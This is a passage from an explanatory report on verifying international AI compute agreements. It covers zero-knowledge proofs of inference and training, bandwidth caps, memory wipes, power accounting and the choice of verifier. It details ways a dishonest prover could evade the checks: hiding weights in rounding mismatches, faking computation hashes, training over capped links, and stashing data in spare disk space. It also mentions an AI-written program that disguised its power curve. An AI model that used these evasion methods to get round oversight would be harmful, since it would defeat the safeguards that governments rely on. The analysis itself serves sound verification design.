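Even though the proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, that statement can reveal something about the model. If the verifier next sends the inputs 1 and 0, the answer is 3, which is the first weight. No single answer from a model with billions of weights reveals that much, but the two sides would still have to limit the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an auditor to test whether a model finds a particular text unusually easy to predict, which suggests that the text was in its training data. A hostile auditor could use a series of such tests to learn what the prover trained on, even if every proof were flawless.

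In most systems, the weights are the only secret the prover starts with. The input, the output and the circuit are public, and the circuit includes the model's architecture (the number and size of its layers and the operations they perform). *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) assumes that the developer has already described the architecture in a technical report. Developers who keep their architecture secret would have to disclose it.

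A treaty verifier should not see customers' questions and answers either, so these can become secret inputs to the proof. The prover would then prove that it knows a question, an answer and a set of weights such that the question and answer match a hash from the network tap, the weights match the commitment to an approved model, and the model produces the answer from the question. The proof has to include the hash calculation, but this adds little work. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that proving a SHA-256 hash of 64 bytes takes about as much work as proving 80 of the model's multiplications.

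### How a short file can vouch for a long calculation

zkLLM's proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up only 188 kilobytes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three techniques that most such proofs combine.

The first is a commitment that the prover can *open* at chosen points, showing that a particular value matches it without revealing the other committed values.

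The second, *sumcheck*, checks the long sums that make up most of a model's work. The prover states the total, and the two sides then test it in rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short formula that leaves half as many terms to check, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. If the total is false, the prover has to defend a new false claim in every round, unless a random number happens to make the claim true, which is very unlikely. At the end, one claim about the committed data remains, and the prover opens the commitment at that point so the verifier can check it. In practice, the prover usually derives the random numbers by hashing the exchange so far, so the two sides don't need to interact live.

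The third technique is for functions that are awkward to express with additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. The two sides agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. For a function of one 16-bit number, the table has 65,536 rows.

### What each side now has to trust

An audit room needs machines from several parties, but with zero-knowledge proofs the prover can use any machines it likes. The verifier's devices never handle the secret data, so the prover doesn't have to shield a room against them. The verifier doesn't have to examine the prover's chips, because a false statement should fail the check regardless of which hardware produced the proof.

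With zero-knowledge proofs, both sides rely on mathematics and software instead of an audit room. zkLLM uses a variant of the Pedersen commitment, which hides the weights even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but binds the prover to them only as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which a quantum computer could. *NanoZK* (2026) depends on the same problem. A prover that secretly had such a computer could forge proofs, so this weakness threatens the verifier more than the prover. Xia and colleagues note that systems based on hash functions would plausibly withstand quantum computers.

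Some systems also need a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public values from a secret random number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. NanoZK needs no such setup. Other systems let several parties add their own randomness in turn, so that forging a proof requires all their secrets. A verifier that has contributed and destroyed its own secret is safe from this kind of forgery, much as in the joint coin flip for network taps.

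The prover's main concern is the software that generates its proofs. This software masks the weights with random numbers. If it reused those numbers or chose them predictably, the proofs could leak the weights and still pass every check. The prover can write the software itself, so this is a case of unilateral trust.

Anyone with the public commitment can check the prover's file, so this kind of proof also convinces outsiders, unlike the neutron test for warheads. If a verifier falsely announced a failed check, others could easily contradict it.

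### What proofs have cost so far

Sun and colleagues proved a pass over 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 803 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the prover does this only once per model. Checking the proof took just under 4 seconds. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, an A100 working at its peak rate needs 0.17 seconds for the pass itself, so proving it took up to 4,700 times as long.

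*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) has since proved whole answers at once instead of single passes, though with much smaller models. Xia and colleagues list two further results from 2026: VeriLoRA, which proves steps of fine-tuning (further training, here of only a small add-on to the model), and a prover from the start-up Attestable.

| System | Date | What the proof covers | Hardware | Proving speed |
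|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | April 2024 | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 122 to 249 seconds |
| DeepProve | June 2026 | Whole answers, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Generated text, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 53 tokens per second |
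| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | Main operations of one pass over 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 131 seconds |

Attestable's prover is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, though it ran on a newer chip. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the prover handles up to 16,000 tokens of context, while the model can take 256,000. By 12 August the company had not named its proof system. Two rival states could not adopt it without knowing this, since each would need to examine the underlying mathematics.

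Proofs remain slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need 256-bit integers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that the work fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

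### Can a sample of proofs be enough?

The verifier doesn't need a proof of every answer. A 2026 argument starts from an experiment with tiny models in which proving a token took more than a million times as long as computing it. At that ratio, a data centre that sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs can still prove one token in a billion. The prover can then expect to send about a billion false tokens before a proof exposes one. At 17 bits per token, those could carry about 2 gigabytes of hidden data, a small fraction of the size of a large model.

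For the 200,000-chip data centre in the network tap example, proving one in a billion would mean about 35,000 proofs a day, which would be plenty.

Generating a token takes little compute only because the model has stored its results for all the earlier ones. A proof cannot assume those stored results are correct, so it must cover the whole preceding context. With 10,000 tokens of context, a proof takes 10,000 times as much compute, and the data centre can produce only three or four a day. At that rate, the 3,000 checks needed to catch a prover that falsifies one conversation in a thousand would take more than two years.

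DeepProve proves a whole answer at once, which spreads the computation over all the answer's tokens. This helps a great deal against a prover that hides one false token in every answer, because each proof covers thousands of tokens. It does little against a prover that falsifies only a few whole conversations, because the verifier still checks only three or four conversations a day.

A lower overhead helps in both cases. At 5,000 times the original work, roughly zkLLM's figure, the same 0.1% of computing power would prove about 700 conversations a day, each 10,000 tokens long, and the verifier would have its 3,000 proofs in under five days. Sampling therefore makes proofs practical if specialised systems remain this efficient on the largest models, but a million-fold overhead would still be too high for long conversations.

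### Proof arithmetic and chip arithmetic

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, without rounding, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. AI chips round constantly, which makes their results depend on that order and also complicates replay.

Most systems avoid the problem by proving the computation of a copy of the model whose weights have been converted to whole numbers. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *OpenLLM* that this conversion takes extra memory and can lose precision. The loss is often small. In zkLLM's test with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a standard measure of prediction error rose from 6.520 to 6.528.

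For verification, however, the copy must also give the same answers as the model that served the customer. It sometimes picks a different token, and a dishonest prover can hide data in these mismatches, as it can in rounding differences during replay. Experiments on several models in 2026 found room for about 0.3 bits of hidden data per token, three times the figure in the worst-case calculation for network taps. At that rate, a prover could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of the same data centre in about 19 hours.

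The prover could remove the mismatch by serving its customers with the whole-number model. Otherwise it has to prove the chip's rounded arithmetic, which made proofs about ten times slower in the same experiments.

Rounding breaks a useful shortcut for checking matrix multiplication. To check that the matrices A and B multiply to C, a verifier can choose a random vector *r* and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. With exact numbers, the two always agree if C is correct. With rounded numbers, they can differ even if the chip made no mistake. As a compromise, Attestable converts the matrix multiplications to whole numbers and proves the other operations in floating point, the rounded format that chips use.

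### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof guarantees only what the circuit requires. Suppose a circuit has to check a whole-number division, such as 17 divided by 5, which gives 3 with remainder 2. A programmer might require that 17 equal the result times 5 plus the remainder, but forget to require that the remainder be smaller than 5. A dishonest prover could then produce a valid proof that the result is 2 with remainder 7.

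Cryptographers call such a circuit *under-constrained*, and they have found these errors in real proof software. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because it uses an honest prover, which always supplies the right result. In a circuit for a language model, one missing condition might let the prover change an intermediate value and steer the answer while the commitment still matched the approved weights.

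A state could plant such an error in the circuit on purpose. But both sides can read the whole circuit, which they cannot do with a processor, and the verifier can write its own program for checking proofs. The two sides could also require proofs from two independently written circuits, so that a forger would need a flaw in each, though this would take roughly twice the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use a single public checking program for every model, which leaves less code to examine than a new circuit for each architecture.

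### Proofs for frontier training

In 2024, Sun and colleagues thought that training large language models might be too complex for proofs of it to be practical. An early system described on the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* page took about a minute to prove each training update for a network with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA has since been used with much larger models, but it trains only a small add-on.

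Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check full-scale training in June 2026. It combines proofs with network taps and random sampling:

1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers its training procedure, its data and the initial weights.
2. At every step of training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer and add the hashes to a public chain. Taps between the servers hash the messages that the servers exchange.
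3. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random number to which it had committed before training began. This number determines which steps and values the prover must account for.
4. The prover reloads the stored weights, repeats the selected steps on its own chips and proves that the sampled values match the hashes and follow from one another as the procedure requires.

The proof checks individual results in the chip's own arithmetic instead of repeating the training. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and tests whether the chip rounded correctly. For each matrix multiplication, it samples 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10^20.

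The training procedure, including the model's architecture, stays secret. The auditor learns only the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

Verification would cost the trainer an estimated 2–10% of the budget for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Most of this comes from making the chips produce identical results every time. The proofs would add about $326,000 for about 10,600 challenges. Ten of these challenges would cover a complete training step, and each of the ten would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. Baker and colleagues had earlier reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

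Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured only part of the slowdown from requiring identical results. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips and found that the requirement reduced training speed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with 8,192. They also tested the software that moves data between chips. For one type of exchange inside a server, the settings that gave identical results reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%. The 2–10% estimate excludes this loss because they expect to write faster software for the exchange.

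The proof costs are projected from an estimated number of operations and an assumed proving speed. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in the chip's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step, because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many specialised parts. Cankaya's replay program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models either.

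Sampling also limits what the scheme can catch. If 1% of the steps are false, 1,000 sampled steps will almost certainly include one, but a sample of that size will miss a single false step in a run of 100,000 99% of the time. Missing an isolated step matters little for a limit on total computation, because a prover has to cheat on a large scale to exceed it. If the prover trains on ten times as much data as it declared, nine out of ten steps use data that it never committed to, and two random checks catch it 99% of the time. Counting the steps recorded by the taps would also reveal any extra ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking compliance with such a limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

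In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, and then proves the model's score. This suits a rule that a model must pass safety tests before release, but because the scheme doesn't use the training history, it cannot show how much computation went into the model.

### Work the prover never declared

A valid proof covers only the work that the prover declared. A data centre that uses 40% of its capacity for a forbidden training run can supply valid proofs for the approved work on the other 60%, and no number of further challenges would expose the forbidden run.

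The proof doesn't show that the declared work took place on the declared machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of "phantom computations", in which a prover publishes hashes that are consistent with each other but do not come from the real run. Their scheme therefore needs the network taps, so that the proof has to match messages recorded by an independent device. But the taps record only traffic between servers, so they can miss work that stays inside one server.

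Proofs could help rule out hidden work if the number of proven operations came close to the chips' maximum. But chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory and often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. The prover would have to fill the unused capacity with dummy calculations and prove those too, and an inspector would still have to count the chips to know their full capacity.

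## Limits on bandwidth and memory in the AI 2040 Plan A

A training run that the prover never declares can escape both proofs and replay, but this matters less if the hardware is physically bad at training. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course of action called Plan A, and much of the plan's verification relies on this idea. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

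Plan A would let monitored data centres keep answering users' requests (*inference*) but make them too slow at training to build a stronger model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so states need a way to check claims that chips do only inference. Plan A would remove the fast cables between racks of chips, limit the speed of the remaining cables and periodically wipe the racks' memory. It would also use network taps and replay to confirm that the traffic comes from approved models and code.

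### Why training needs faster links than inference

Two networks usually connect the racks in an AI data centre. The *backend network* carries the data that racks exchange during training. The *frontend network* carries users' questions and the model's answers, and occasionally a whole model when a rack loads one.

In a simple training setup, each rack holds a copy of the model and works on different data. At every step, each rack calculates a *gradient*, which is a list of adjustments to the model's parameters. The racks have to combine their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. If a step takes ten seconds, each rack has to send about 100 gigabytes a second.

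Inference uses bandwidth mostly for text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how much from Google's figures for late 2025, when the company processed 480 trillion tokens a month on hardware equal to roughly 3 million H100 chips. That works out to about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100 chips. The training run in the example needs 5 million times as much bandwidth.

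Removing the backend network would therefore do little harm to inference. Some inference software uses it to transfer a model's stored results for earlier tokens, but developers could probably rewrite the software to keep these results within one rack. Alternatively, a few racks could share a small backend network that connects to nothing else.

By a rough estimate, the frontend network can carry about a terabyte a second per rack, compared with four for the backend network, so a cheating prover could send a one-terabyte gradient over it in about a second. The verifier therefore has to cap the frontend links too. At 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for inference, the same gradient would take about 28 hours to send, and a training step that used to take ten seconds would take 10,000 times as long.

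Scher and Thiergart propose a much lower cap of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction. In their example, inference needs about 85 kilobytes a second and training spread over separate groups of chips needs 13.1 megabytes a second, so the cap would leave enough bandwidth for inference but slow that training about a hundredfold. Loading a large Llama model at this speed would take about 75 days, so the links would have to open fully at times, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier would then need to make sure that only an approved model passed through.

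A cap designed for text would also rule out some legitimate services. Video generation sends out far more data, and AI agents that watch a screen take in far more. Allowing for these without letting training data or new weights through is still an open problem.

### Training over slow links

The obvious way around a bandwidth cap is to communicate less. In methods such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with SparseLoCo. The racks exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each update was 146 times smaller than the full set of weight changes stored as 32-bit numbers.

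A published estimate applies those figures to a trillion-parameter model under a 10 MB/s cap:

- The full set of changes takes up 4 terabytes, and compression reduces it to about 27 gigabytes.
- Sending 27 gigabytes at 10 MB/s takes about 46 minutes.
- Thirty steps of ten seconds each take 5 minutes.

Each rack would therefore compute for 5 minutes out of every 51, so training would be about ten times slower than normal, compared with 10,000 times slower for ordinary training.

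The estimate assumes that a method tested with 20 copies of a much smaller model would work just as well with thousands of racks. Nobody has retrained Covenant-72B in the ordinary way to see how much quality it lost. In a controlled comparison using a model with 2 billion parameters, 16 copies that exchanged updates every 50 steps matched ordinary training, but the copies compressed their updates only 16-fold.

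Recent tests still use small models and comparatively fast links. *SPICE* (2026) trained eight copies of a model over links capped at 1 to 10 gigabits a second. At 1 gigabit a second, its method gave a 134-million-parameter model 6% lower prediction error than a rival method did in the same time. That link could still carry about 90,000 times as much data per parameter as a 10 MB/s link could for a trillion-parameter model.

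The estimate could also understate what a cheater can do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites a project that trained separate parts of a model for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. A rack of 100 chips would take about four days to do that much training. If this method worked for a frontier model, each rack could send a full one-terabyte update in 28 of those 96 hours while continuing to train, and the 10 MB/s cap would hardly slow the run. In principle, a gradient contains no more information than the data that produced it, so compression might one day shrink it a millionfold.

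The slowdown from the cap alone is therefore very uncertain. The cap is cheap and reveals almost nothing about the prover's work, but the verifier would have to review it whenever training methods improved.

### Wiping the memory

Training with little communication requires each rack to keep its own altered copy of the model between exchanges, and periodic memory wipes would destroy that copy. After a wipe, the rack would reload an approved model over a fast link, but any other data would have to come back through the capped link.

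The amount that can come back before the next wipe is simply the cap multiplied by the time between wipes:

| Time between wipes | At 100 kilobytes a second | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 megabytes | 3 gigabytes |
| 1 hour | 360 megabytes | 36 gigabytes |
| 1 day | 8.6 gigabytes | 864 gigabytes |

At 10 MB/s, a compressed update of 27 gigabytes could be sent within an hour. But a wiped rack needs every change since training began, and after many updates these changes affect nearly all the weights. If they total a terabyte, a daily wipe leaves too little time to restore them. A prover could get around this by training a model made of small, independent parts, so the safe interval between wipes depends on the smallest part worth restoring.

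The verifier cannot just ask the prover to delete everything, because deleted data and hidden data look the same from outside. Instead, it makes the prover fill the memory with something else. Cryptographers call this a *proof of secure erasure*:

1. The verifier sends a random starting value, from which the prover's machine calculates a long series of numbers and writes them into all of its memory.
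2. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions.
3. The machine has to answer before a deadline that is too short for it to recalculate a missing number.
4. The verifier calculates the right answers from the same starting value and compares them.

Because the numbers look random, the machine cannot compress them to make room for something else. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of chip memory, and a hidden one-gigabyte model would take up about 0.005% of it. By the sampling formula given earlier, the verifier would have to check nearly 60,000 positions to detect the model with 95% confidence.

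The deadline works because each number is a hash of its own position and of several earlier numbers. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the rule is

L(*n*) = H(*n*, L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₖ)),

where L(*n*) is the number at position *n*, H is the hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier positions it depends on. A prover that threw away one number would have to recalculate a long chain to get it back. Amodo Design allowed a millisecond for each answer. Its test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so it used only numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to recover.

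### Amodo Design's first test

Amodo Design first overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, as well as an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 chips could do the same calculations and scaled the results up to a newer GB200 system.

The numbers took a lot of computation to produce, because most of them are only steps towards the ones that are hard enough to recover. Filling 130 gigabytes in one piece would have required 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 times as many as fit in the memory, and taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small pieces made filling it much faster. Amodo Design estimates that a GB200 tray, one of the servers in a rack, would need 43 minutes to fill its working memory.

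The disks are slower. Amodo Design's one-terabyte test drive was advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s, but after about 12 gigabytes its speed dropped to less than a twentieth of that. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At this rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system one drive at a time would take over 24 hours.

Some memory also survives the wipe. The operating system and drivers have to stay in place, though Amodo Design expects to reduce them to less than a gigabyte. Disks are a bigger problem because they contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach. Amodo Design's figures for individual devices appear to imply about 110 terabytes of such storage across a full rack, enough for several complete training states of a trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 terabytes each. To use it, the prover would have to replace the software inside its drives,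 which a government could presumably do.

The simplest improvement is to keep all disks outside the racks and load approved models from a separate store. This would remove the hidden disk space and reduce the wipe to 43 minutes. Another proposal is to connect the racks to a few verifier-controlled servers over the old backend cables. At 4 terabytes a second, the servers could fill a rack with random data in minutes, but the verifier would have to make sure the cables carried no data between the racks. Briefly cutting the power might be faster still, if nobody could recover data left in the chips afterwards. Amodo Design plans to try writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of each system at a time.

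Even a 43-minute wipe limits how often the verifier can ask for one. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the prover's computing time, while a wipe after every hour of work would take up 42%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that wipes would have to come every few minutes to stop a prover from restoring small models, and no tested method is nearly fast enough for that.

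All connected machines also have to be wiped together. Otherwise, the prover could move its data to a neighbouring machine and back. According to Cankaya, a server takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own working memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. A deadline of one millisecond therefore leaves ample time to fetch an answer from another server. A timing device close to the memory might detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of nobody who has demonstrated this across servers. Physically disconnecting the machines would be more reliable. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

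### Accounting for the work with power readings

A prover with no time, memory or electricity to spare could not do much hidden work. The verifier can therefore estimate the hardware's total work and subtract the declared work. Plan A leaves out power readings, but they could supplement its limits on bandwidth and memory because a meter outside the machine has no access to the prover's data.

The meter records the power used for calculations plus overhead, such as fans and idle circuits. Suppose it reads 700 watts, of which 200 are overhead. If a trillion operations take one joule, the machine is doing 500 trillion operations a second. But the prover might be able to halve the energy per operation by changing the numbers it multiplies or the format it stores them in. The machine could then do 1,000 trillion operations a second at the same meter reading, and a prover that declared 500 trillion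 could hide the other 500 trillion.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the prover controls all these conditions, as well as the clock speed and the machine's idle states, while the verifier sees only the total. Even with replay and the strictest operating conditions, hidden work of up to about 6% of the machine's declared capacity could go undetected in the readings. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of computation, so even this result, measured on one type of chip, falls slightly short.

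The shape of the power curve is no better evidence. In a 2026 demonstration, an AI model wrote a training program that drew between about 100 and 250 watts depending on how it divided its matrix multiplications. The choice of divisions made the power curve trace the outline of a reclining man, while the training calculations remained correct to the last bit. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detect training from a wider set of signals, including temperature, clock speed and memory use, but the chip reports these itself, so a prover could falsify them.

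Memory may be easier to account for than power. The verifier could replay a sample of requests to learn how much memory the declared work needs, then require the prover to fill the rest with random numbers and challenge it while the rack is running. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubted that states could introduce such checks at short notice, but a note added later says memory challenges and replay are probably workable. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps, because a precise version might need a probe at every server.

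### What each side has to accept

These methods protect the prover's secrets well. The verifier learns how much data crosses each link, how much power the building uses and how much memory each machine has, but doesn't need to see weights, code or conversations. Replay is the part of Plan A that could expose those. Because its default version accepts considerable openness between the parties, Plan A treats this exposure as a concern mainly for less transparent versions.

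In return, the prover gives up the use of the fast network it paid for, loses computing time to wipes and has to rewrite software. Its chips also become unsuitable for permitted training, which would need a separate site with different checks. A false alarm or a stuck cap could interrupt services to customers, so the prover has to trust the verifier's equipment not to disrupt its work.

The verifier has to be confident that it knows what is in the building. A bandwidth cap, like the network taps, needs a guarded perimeter, though small leaks matter little. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a leak of a few kilobits a second would be useless for ordinary distributed training. At 5 kilobits a second, sending the compressed 27-gigabyte update would take about 17 months.

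The memory test has less room for error. If a server contains more memory than its specification lists, the prover can fill the declared memory and keep a model in the rest. The prover could also add a faster hashing chip. In Amodo Design's test, a processor 1.6 times as fast as the one measured could have recalculated a missing number before the deadline. The verifier would need to open and inspect a sample of servers, and to set the deadline based on the fastest hardware a state could build.

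### Hidden data centres

None of these limits affect chips in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. If a prover hides a share *h* of its computing power, and the limits make training *s* times slower on the rest, it can still train at a speed of about

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*

compared with using all its chips freely. The table gives the result for three hidden shares:

| Hidden share | 10 times slower | 100 times slower | 1,000 times slower | 10,000 times slower |
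|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 1.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 1.50% | 1.41% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.10% | 5.01% |

If the prover has hidden 0.1% of its chips, the verifier benefits from making training on the other chips up to about 1,000 times slower. If 5% are hidden, going from 100 to 10,000 times slower reduces the prover's total training speed by only a sixth, so the verifier would do better to look for the hidden chips.

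The first two shares come from the plan's own estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement. The 80% confidence interval for what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median, before accounting for the chance of detection, is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. By Shavit's figures, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a day.

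*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses a figure of 5% of a single developer's or country's computing power. It notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%, and predicts that chips will be easier to count than missiles.

The formula assumes that the hidden and monitored chips work separately, but they could do more together through reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating and scoring the model's attempts at a task, which is inference and needs no fast links. The prover could use its monitored chips for the attempts and its hidden ones to calculate the new weights. It would need to send the weights to the monitored chips, which takes about 8 hours for a 3-gigabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second. It would also need to get the best attempts out,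 perhaps disguised as rounding errors in ordinary answers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any of which would probably defeat this plan with current methods: accounting for more than 95% of the monitored computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or reducing the hidden capacity in the answers to less than 0.01%. The best measured tolerance for rounding, 0.5%, is 50 times too high. Exact replay could meet the third target if it works at scale, so it looks more promising than wipes that take 43 minutes. By the article's estimate, working around such measures would take developers at least a year, or less if AI did the research.

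Plan A also tries to make hidden chips matter less by letting monitored computing power grow while restricting research into better algorithms. A secret project can pick up a leaked algorithm but cannot easily obtain more chips, so its share of total computing power shrinks. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the added chips "dry tinder" because a government could quickly turn them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a collapse as a bigger danger than a covert project and recommends that governments prepare ways to destroy each other's computing power if one happens. After a collapse, a government would need some time to reinstall a backend network that had been removed, but it could lift the caps on the remaining links at once.

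## Who acts as verifier, and what happens when a check fails

Someone has to own the verifier's machines, choose the challenges and decide what a failed check means. In nuclear arms control, both rival states and an international agency have done this job. A domestic regulator or a private auditor could also do it, at least within one country.

### Four possible verifiers

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons directly. Baker and colleagues note that the two told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that in nuclear arms control, staff of the inspected side accompany inspectors at all times. A rival state has the strongest reason to inspect carefully, and it can bring processors it made itself. It also has the strongest reason to steal what it sees or make a false accusation. Smaller countries could benefit from these inspections, because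 the United States and China would each want to catch the other's violations for its own sake. But the smaller countries would have to rely on each rival's claims about the other.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear agreements on behalf of many states. It checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues developed their four subgoals from these two checks. IAEA inspectors read their instruments' logs on site while the facility owner supervises. The owner can examine a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions.

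The IAEA refers violations to states, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council, rather than punishing them itself. An AI agency that did the same would have little power over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto the Council's resolutions. The agency would also have no chip industry, so it would have to buy processors from a member state and persuade the others to accept them. It could still supply the third cluster in Cankaya's audit room, where nobody has to trust any single machine.

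A domestic regulator can demand records, enter buildings and fine companies. These powers are enough for national rules but not for a treaty between rivals. Cankaya assumes that a cheating government works with its companies, which would make the regulator part of the prover.

Private auditors could do some of a regulator's work. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill, GAAIA, that would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire a private auditor, licensed by the US government body CAISI, for regular audits. The auditor would assess whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, whereas auditors under Illinois's SB 315 assess only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Companies would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them, and a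 Chinese government probably wouldn't see an auditor licensed by the US government as neutral.

### Who on the prover's side is to blame

The prover may consist of a state, the company that owns the data centre and a customer who rents the chips. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips and declares that it runs an approved model on them. The owner passes this declaration to the government, which includes it in its report to the other state. If a replay later fails, the hash shows which building the data came from, but not which of the three lied.

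A check may fail because the customer loaded a forbidden model. It may also fail because the owner ran a compressed copy of the approved model to save money while charging for the full one. This is commercial fraud, but it looks like a treaty violation. The government may also have set up the customer as a front.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to assign blame. The owner and the government are closer to the chips than a foreign verifier, so they should usually notice a violation first. Suspicion falls on the customer if the owner reports the violation, and otherwise on the owner. The same reasoning applies to a government and the companies on its territory.

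This rule can put the blame on the wrong party. An owner that offers Confidential Computing to its cloud customers cannot read their work, so it may have seen nothing to report. A guilty owner could also accuse an innocent customer once it learns that the verifier has challenged a suspicious record. A report made before the challenge is therefore much better evidence than one made afterwards.

### One failed check

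Suppose the approved model answered a question in March and the verifier challenges the record in May. The prover supplies the data, and it matches the hash, but a rerun in the audit room gives a different answer from the fortieth token onwards. The two sides have agreed to exact replay, so the prover cannot attribute the difference to ordinary rounding.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
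|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A bit flipped in the prover's chip in March, or in a replay machine in May | Only one chip's records fail, or a second replay matches |
| Software error | The prover recorded the wrong settings, or the checking program has a bug | The replay matches after someone corrects the error |
| False declaration | A different model ran, or the chip did undeclared work at the same time | Records from other chips on the same job also fail |
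| Dishonest verifier device | The verifier's machine reports a mismatch that did not occur | The prover's and the third party's machines both find a match |

Repeating the replay on all three clusters is a good first step. If only the verifier's cluster finds a mismatch, that cluster is probably at fault, though the fault may be accidental rather than malicious. If all three agree with one another but not with the record, something went wrong in March.

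The clusters can then try other settings. If the answer matches when they use a batch of nine requests instead of the declared eight, the prover may have either miscounted or hidden the ninth request. Correcting the setting therefore explains the mismatch but does not rule out deception.

If no setting works, a hardware fault is still possible. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found at most about one error per billion device-hours, and the other at most about thirty. At the higher rate, 100,000 memory devices would have about 26 errors a year. Such errors are rare, but one flipped bit in a stored weight could spoil many answers until the chip reloads the model, so several mismatches from one chip don't prove that the prover lied.

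The verifier learns more by challenging records from other chips on the same job. If a tenth of those chips ran a different model, checking 30 more records from randomly chosen chips would reveal at least one more mismatch about 96% of the time.

### How the response escalates

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, each more costly than the one before:

1. **Ask for clarification.** The prover may find that it logged the wrong software version. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle such questions quickly.
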